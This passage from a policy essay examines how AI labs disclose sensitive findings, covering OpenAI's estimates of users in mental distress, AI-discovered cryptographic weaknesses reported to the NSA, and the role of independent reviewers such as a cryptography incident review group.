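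Readers also needed to know how often the detection method was wrong. If it wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 unaffected users, each row would include about 400,000 people by mistake. That is a third of the 1.2 million in the suicide row and most of the 560,000 in the psychosis row. The clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement was about the quality of replies, so it doesn't show how often the method was wrong about whether a user was unwell.

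A weekly figure also leaves the yearly number very uncertain. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by also publishing a monthly figure. None of these numbers shows that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot for help.

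Neither the public nor a regulator needs the conversations. Independent clinicians could read a random sample, with names removed, on OpenAI's premises and report how often they agreed with the classifier. The company's own clinical advisers are a poor substitute, however skilled, because OpenAI chose them and did not describe them as auditing its counts.

Regulators have a stronger claim to the failures than to the counts of distress. They could use the rate of harmful replies to teenagers, for example, to decide whether age checks work. Other labs would benefit most from the definitions and invented test conversations. Sharing these carries hardly any risk and would let the public compare chatbots.

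### Case three, the record: weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in practice. AI models have become good at looking for shortcuts to solving them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details.

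On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that those conversations had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

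The public first heard officially on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the guidance.

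| Fact | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Some widely used cryptography is weaker than people thought | The US government, which had been in talks with the labs since the summer; the public since December 2 |
| The official post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses | The public |
| Which algorithms are affected, and how badly | The companies and the government; neither has told the public |
| The methods and the exact dates of discovery | Restricted; the companies say they will not publish them |
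| When Anthropic and OpenAI will finish replacing their own cryptography | The public: the first half of 2027, earlier for critical systems |

Some other companies know more than the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had received a briefing but could not give all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older methods, were affected. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, and its price fell as much as 14% after his posts, from about $59,300 to $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*), though prices were already falling.

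Experts tried to deduce what the advisory left out. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) studied the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to look for and concluded that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) found the same list less revealing, because earlier NSA guidance had already favoured the alternatives. He thought no one could tell from the public wording which of them was right.

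The government's other requests caused a separate dispute. Two anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. VandeHei likewise reported a request to pause but could not tell whether every lab had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) described on December 8 how the NSA then pushed back on the reports.

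The best-known critic of a slowdown is Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose carefully when a discovery threatens systems in use, since defenders may need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography earned its reputation through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed with her article. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

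Altman was more sympathetic to official control, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. In the Reuters story, security researcher Christopher Soghoian said of the proposed rules that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work instead.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also attacked the secrecy about what the labs had found. NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had issued one short statement that named no algorithms. As Soghoian understood it, the outside experts who knew more had promised not to talk and risked losing access if they did. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

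### Case three, analysis

This is a borderline deployment fact because the models were still in testing. But the companies were using them internally for real research, and the results concern systems that billions of people rely on.

Withholding the method is easy to justify. Even two of the best-informed companies expect to need until 2027 to finish replacing their cryptography, and publishing a working attack before then could do enormous harm. An ordinary 90-day disclosure deadline would be far too short. Some danger will remain even after migration, because new cryptography can't protect the encrypted messages that adversaries are already storing in the hope of reading them later.

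The arguments for and against naming the affected algorithms are more evenly balanced. A bank that knew that only 256-bit curves were affected might be able to switch quickly to a stronger older method while it prepared for the full move. Without that information, it has to guess or treat everything as equally urgent. But official confirmation would also help attackers decide where to concentrate, and a foreign intelligence agency would value certainty more than a rumour. Still, every such agency already knew from the December 2 announcement that there was something to find, and experts had publicly named the most likely candidate within hours. The remaining benefit of silence therefore seems modest, and it shrinks as large providers replace the vulnerable systems.

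Secrecy may not last long. According to one Reuters source, Chinese models are an estimated 90 days behind American ones. If that holds for cryptography, and the labs made their discoveries in the summer, a Chinese lab could be close to finding the same weaknesses. This is a rough guess, because the companies have withheld the dates and a general gap between models is weak evidence of what each lab is looking for.

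The decision rule covers who should receive a fact, not whether anyone should discover it, so it cannot settle the argument over a pause. Goldwasser's distinction is still useful. A pause limits what spies can steal from the labs, and VandeHei reports that such theft was one fear among intelligence officials. But it also stops the labs from finding out whether the replacement algorithms have weaknesses, just as governments press everyone to adopt them. If the work must shrink, testing the new standards should be the last part to stop.

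The NSA may not meet the requirement by Kolt and colleagues that a government recipient be able to respond impartially, because an agency that breaks codes can gain from keeping a weakness secret. Its conduct in this case is fairly reassuring, since it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. NIST has less of a conflict of interest and sets the standards most businesses follow, so it should have the same information.

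### Who stood between the government and the public?

The best example of a working middle audience comes from a separate set of Anthropic's results. On November 16, 2026, the company showed several cryptographers its findings about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It published the findings two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, explained that the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from practical. The group advised people to continue moving to the new standards.

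Otto (2026) had reported the launch of the Cryptography Incident Review Group only the day before, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The group lists 21 members, most of them at universities in several countries, and one of its purposes is to advise on how to disclose a break. It seems well suited to receive the secret findings, but there is no public sign that it has. Cloudflare has received them, and perhaps some individual experts have too, so this case has a middle audience. Its members cannot explain what they know, so the public has only hints from a chief executive and guesses from engineers.

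A secret is harder to keep among 21 academics than among a handful of officials, and some of the academics might refuse a clearance or fail to get one. Three or four members would be enough to examine the attack under strict confidentiality and publish only their view of how soon an ordinary business needs to act.

In the espionage case, the victims and some industry partners received private information, but nobody outside Anthropic had both the access to check its account and the freedom to publish their findings. A security company or an auditor could have done this in the two months before publication.

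OpenAI's estimates had no middle audience. Clinicians advised the company and regulators could demand answers, but no independent reviewer checked the counts for the public. This gap would be the easiest of the three to close. Reviewers would need to protect users' privacy, but they would have no method of attack to keep secret and could publish nearly all their conclusions.
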